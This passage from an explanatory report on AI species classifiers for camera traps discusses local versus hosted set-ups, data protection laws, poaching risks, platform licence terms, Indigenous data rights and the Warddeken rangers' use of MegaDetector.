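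In the fully local set-up, each camera uploads its photographs straight to the project's computer. The software checks for new files every ten seconds. It opens a file only after the file has stopped growing for five seconds and, for the usual JPEG format, the end-of-file marker has arrived. The model then identifies the animal. If the species is on the project's watch-list and the score is high enough (0.5 by default), the software emails the photograph to the rangers. An earlier version, which didn't wait for uploads to finish, opened a photograph one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the incomplete picture and sent no alert.

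The current version sent alerts about six seconds after an upload finished. Fergus measured this on a powerful desktop computer, with a script standing in for the camera and a mail server on the same machine. The six seconds don't include the upload, which can take tens of seconds on a weak signal, or the time the alert takes to reach a ranger's phone. The first photograph after a restart took 70 seconds. Fergus expects 8 to 20 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. He hasn't yet measured delays at any of the sites that use the software.

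Two systems used in Gabon also keep photographs on site. Whytock and colleagues attached a small computer to a camera and sent only the species label by satellite, which took a median of 7.35 minutes in an area without mobile coverage. Mbaza AI, the forest classifier that did poorly on the videos from Kibale, runs offline on a desktop computer and processes folders of stored images, so it doesn't send alerts.

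Running the software locally passes many of the host's duties to field staff, who have to keep the power on, install updates, make backups and let the cameras reach the computer without letting intruders in. They also have to keep the software's control page off the network because it has no password.

Field staff also have to choose the model. Both Kenyan sites run YOLO26x, although Trap Tracker RT could run the more accurate DeepFaune-SSA instead. In Fergus's African test, YOLO26x found no animal in about a quarter of the images. At one of the sites, Project PARC, when the model detects an elephant, the alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well that the project shares with the local community. If the model misses the elephant, the valve stays shut. The one-quarter figure is an average over many species, so the rate for elephants could be much lower.

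### Photographs of people and of poached animals

Over 90% of the camera-trap researchers in a survey that Fergus cites had photographed people, usually by accident. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data in all four countries where Conservation AI's partners worked. Fergus summarises the rules for sending such data abroad from the three African ones:

| Country | Law | Conditions for sending personal data abroad |
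| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 | Comparable protection abroad, consent or another listed exception |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act 2019 | Proof of safeguards to the Data Commissioner; the law also allows a requirement to process data in Kenya |
| Uganda | Data Protection and Privacy Act 2019 | Equivalent protection abroad or consent; the Act also covers companies abroad that process the data |

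Consent is rarely practical, because nobody is there to ask a person who walks past a camera at night. A photograph that shows only a pangolin isn't personal data, so a project could remove the pictures of people and send the rest. A model that runs abroad can only check photographs that have already left the country, so the filter has to run on site, though it will miss some people. In the British Columbia test, MegaDetector found 95% of the images of people at a strict threshold, so about one in 20 would still have been sent.

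Photographs of animals carry a different risk, because a series of dated images of rhinos from known cameras shows a poacher where to look. Fergus cites work documenting that poachers and collectors have used published locations of rare species, and that people have used tracking-tag data to find and kill animals. Neither case involved a service for classifying camera-trap images, so the harm is only predicted for these services.

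Wildlife Insights reduces the risk in its public data. For any camera that has photographed a threatened land vertebrate, it cuts the coordinates to one decimal place, a step of about 11 kilometres, and hides the location's name. This conceals the exact spot, such as a waterhole, but can still reveal the reserve, since a small reserve can fit inside a single step. Projects still have to give the platform the exact coordinates, so they have to trust its staff and security.

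### What Wildlife Insights offers and what it asks for

The main version of Wildlife Insights' terms of use, last revised in June 2023, lists Friends of the North Carolina Museum of Natural Sciences as the platform's operator, acting for a group of core member institutions. Another version lists the Conservation International Foundation instead. The platform runs on Google's cloud.

A project keeps ownership of its images but grants the operator a free, worldwide and permanent licence to use them to develop image-recognition models that advance conservation technology. The operator can pass this right on to others, including Google, for the same purpose. If the platform closes, users get 90 days' notice, and the licences they granted continue. If an organisation closes its account, control of its data passes to the operator. The law of North Carolina governs disputes, except for government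 users whose own law prohibits this.

Projects can hide their images from other users for up to 48 months, but the licence to develop models has no exception for embargoed images.

Microsoft can change the terms of *Sparrow Studio*, its dashboard for wildlife monitoring, without telling users, while Wildlife Insights promises to announce material changes. Microsoft also prohibits using the dashboard for surveillance or to capture data on people. These terms aren't unusually strict for a hosted service, but an anti-poaching project would struggle to comply, since its cameras are often there to photograph people.

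Wildlife Insights has no public price list. According to its *Subscriptions and Pricing*, it expects government organisations and companies to pay a fee based on their size, location, number of cameras and volume of data. Academic users, individuals without an organisation, Indigenous groups and government staff in developing countries use it free. Paid plans can include a say in new features and a copy of the data stored in a chosen region, while free users have to ask about these benefits. A Kenyan agency could therefore have to negotiate for a copy stored in Kenya, even if it needs local storage more than paying users do. The original data could still be stored elsewhere.

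There is a good case for accepting such terms. A country with few labelled photographs benefits from other countries' images of the same species. A jaguar photographed in Suriname can help a model recognise one in Colombia. Google also released SpeciesNet's weights for anyone to use, so contributors can keep using the model after they leave the platform. A shared format makes it easier to combine surveys, and one team can maintain software that dozens of projects would otherwise each have to build.

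Wildlife Insights presents a rapid national survey of medium and large mammals and birds in Colombia as an example of its use. The country's camera-trapping network, Red Otus, ran the survey with the Humboldt Institute, a biodiversity research body. Another example is a class at the University of Queensland, where about 50 students checked the labels for a survey of more than 130,000 images in an hour. Both are the platform's own success stories, so they don't show how often it works this well.

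Colombia's network decides where its cameras go and what to study, while the platform's operator and core members set the terms and Google develops the model. By contrast, the Wildlife Observatory of Australia (WildObs) adapted SpeciesNet's open weights to its own list of 15 labels without having to ask Google for each change. The list leaves out many local species, but Australian researchers chose it and can revise it.

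### Indigenous data and the Warddeken rangers

Many scientific databases follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These principles make it easier for anyone to use the data, but they don't address whether the people whose land it describes agree to that use. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which cover that question. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

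Wildlife Insights partly meets these principles. Indigenous groups can use it for free and request an embargo with no end date. But authority to control would normally include the right to withdraw, and the permanent licence may allow a group's images to be used for training models even after the group removes them from public view.

The Mongabay commentary *AI centered conservation efforts can only be ethical if Indigenous people help* (2026) argues that Indigenous people should help lead AI conservation projects. A project in the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area, in West Arnhem, northern Australia, comes closer to this than most. Rangers there use camera traps to study how land management affects animals that matter to them culturally or for conservation. After long consultation, Warddeken Land Management worked with Charles Darwin University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency,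 to introduce MegaDetector.

The detector cut the number of images that people had to look at by 81.4%, from 925,088 to 172,290, according to Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026). Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026) gives 81.4% as the fall in workload, but the rangers' hours fell by less. They spent an average of 41.8 hours a fortnight on data processing instead of 52.6, and finished in two months instead of six. If those averages held throughout, the total fell by roughly three-quarters, from about 680 hours to 180.

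The rangers used the time to identify species, do other land management and record their languages. They also made posters, newsletters and videos and ran workshops. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, said it was important to talk to elders about how to use the technology.

This division of work avoids several of the problems with classifiers in new regions. MegaDetector has no species list, so it can't assign a local animal to a foreign category, and people who know the animals still name them. However, the rangers depend on an outside model to find animals, and they no longer look at the other 752,798 images. Those images include any small or distant animals the detector missed, so a random sample of them would be worth checking.

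### Harms that South African researchers foresee

In The Conversation's *AI in nature conservation* (2026), five South African researchers warn that communities living off the land could see cameras as an intrusion, turn against conservation and sabotage the equipment. They also fear that automation could eliminate jobs and speed up the loss of people who can identify species, which is already more severe in the poorer, species-rich countries of Africa. These are also the people who can find a model's mistakes. The researchers give the example of a sound model trained in a city that wrongly detects pigeons everywhere in a natural area.

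Their strongest warning, that AI will reinforce colonial systems and marginalise Indigenous communities, concerns the use of chatbots as a shortcut for summarising knowledge and informing decisions in Africa. Chatbots draw heavily on publications from wealthy universities, while species classifiers learn from labelled images. Classifiers have geographical gaps too, but the argument about chatbots isn't evidence for them.

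*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) describes how 14 specialists proposed 51 emerging issues. They scored the issues anonymously before and after a long online discussion, in which two people were assigned to criticise each one. Two of the final ten issues were about AI. The scoring favoured issues that were unfamiliar or about to become more intense, so the list reflects what the specialists expect over the next five to ten years and doesn't measure harm that has already happened.

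There is already evidence for some of these forecasts. Seymour and colleagues expect identification tools to exclude rare species because the tools need large training sets, and some models already have missing or unreliable labels for rare animals. Fergus notes that theft and vandalism of camera traps are widespread, but a thief may want the camera and not care about privacy. The Warddeken project is a small counterexample to the forecast of lost jobs and skills, because its rangers kept their work and spent more of it identifying species. But the project consulted the rangers first and deliberately kept people in the process, so a project that introduces AI to cut staff could easily have the opposite result.

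Surveillance is still a concern when the system is local, because a camera that alerts rangers to a poacher can also alert them to someone collecting firewood. A local organisation decides who receives the alerts, but the people in the photographs may not have a say in that organisation.

### Whether local models end dependence

A regional model gives its users more control over the label list, but it usually depends on work that only large organisations can afford. DeepFaune-UK, for example, relies on MegaDetector, DeepFaune and an image model from Meta. One full training run of the British model used about 0.19 kilowatt-hours on the graphics processor, roughly enough to boil two litres of water. That figure excludes the energy used to develop those three earlier models.

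Progress also depends on those developers. On the main British test, a newer base model improved accuracy more than a tenfold increase in training images did. Fergus concludes that small teams can follow advances quickly and cheaply but are unlikely to lead them.

Licence terms can change from one version of a model to the next. Meta distributes its image model DINOv2 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but it wrote its own licence for the successor, DINOv3. That licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who distributes an adapted model to pass on the same terms. DeepFaune's licence forbids adding restrictions to adapted versions, and Fergus points out that it may conflict with DINOv3's. DeepFaune's latest release already has this problem, and the newer DeepFaune-UK inherits it. MegaDetector v6 is under the AGPL, which can oblige people who build software on the detector to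 publish their own source code.

So users of a local model still depend on developers, but the copies they have downloaded keep working if a developer stops releasing open weights, and the Apache licence on those copies can't be withdrawn. When a hosted service closes, its alerts stop. Users of downloaded copies lose later improvements, but these don't always help at new sites. For example, the newer DeepFaune-UK was hardly more accurate than the older one on photographs from contributors with no known images in the training archive.

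Training the whole model locally would reduce the dependence further, but it takes many more labelled images than fine-tuning, and a small reserve is least likely to have photographs of its rarest animals.

A cheaper protection is to make it easy to leave a provider. A project can keep its original photographs, its checked labels, a copy of the model it uses, and a set of local test images for comparing any replacement. *wildtag.ai* (Cowans, 2026) presents a free desktop program that runs established models offline, lets several people check the labels, and exports the results in Camtrap DP, a standard format for camera-trap data. Someone still has to maintain the program, but the project can use its records without it.

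Local upkeep is still the hardest part for many groups. Someone has to test the models when cameras or seasons change, and notice when a computer in a ranger station has stopped. Fergus recommends hosting the software locally if an organisation already has some computing skills or a partner who can provide them. For a small project with neither, and with few photographs of people or poached animals, a hosted service may be more dependable.
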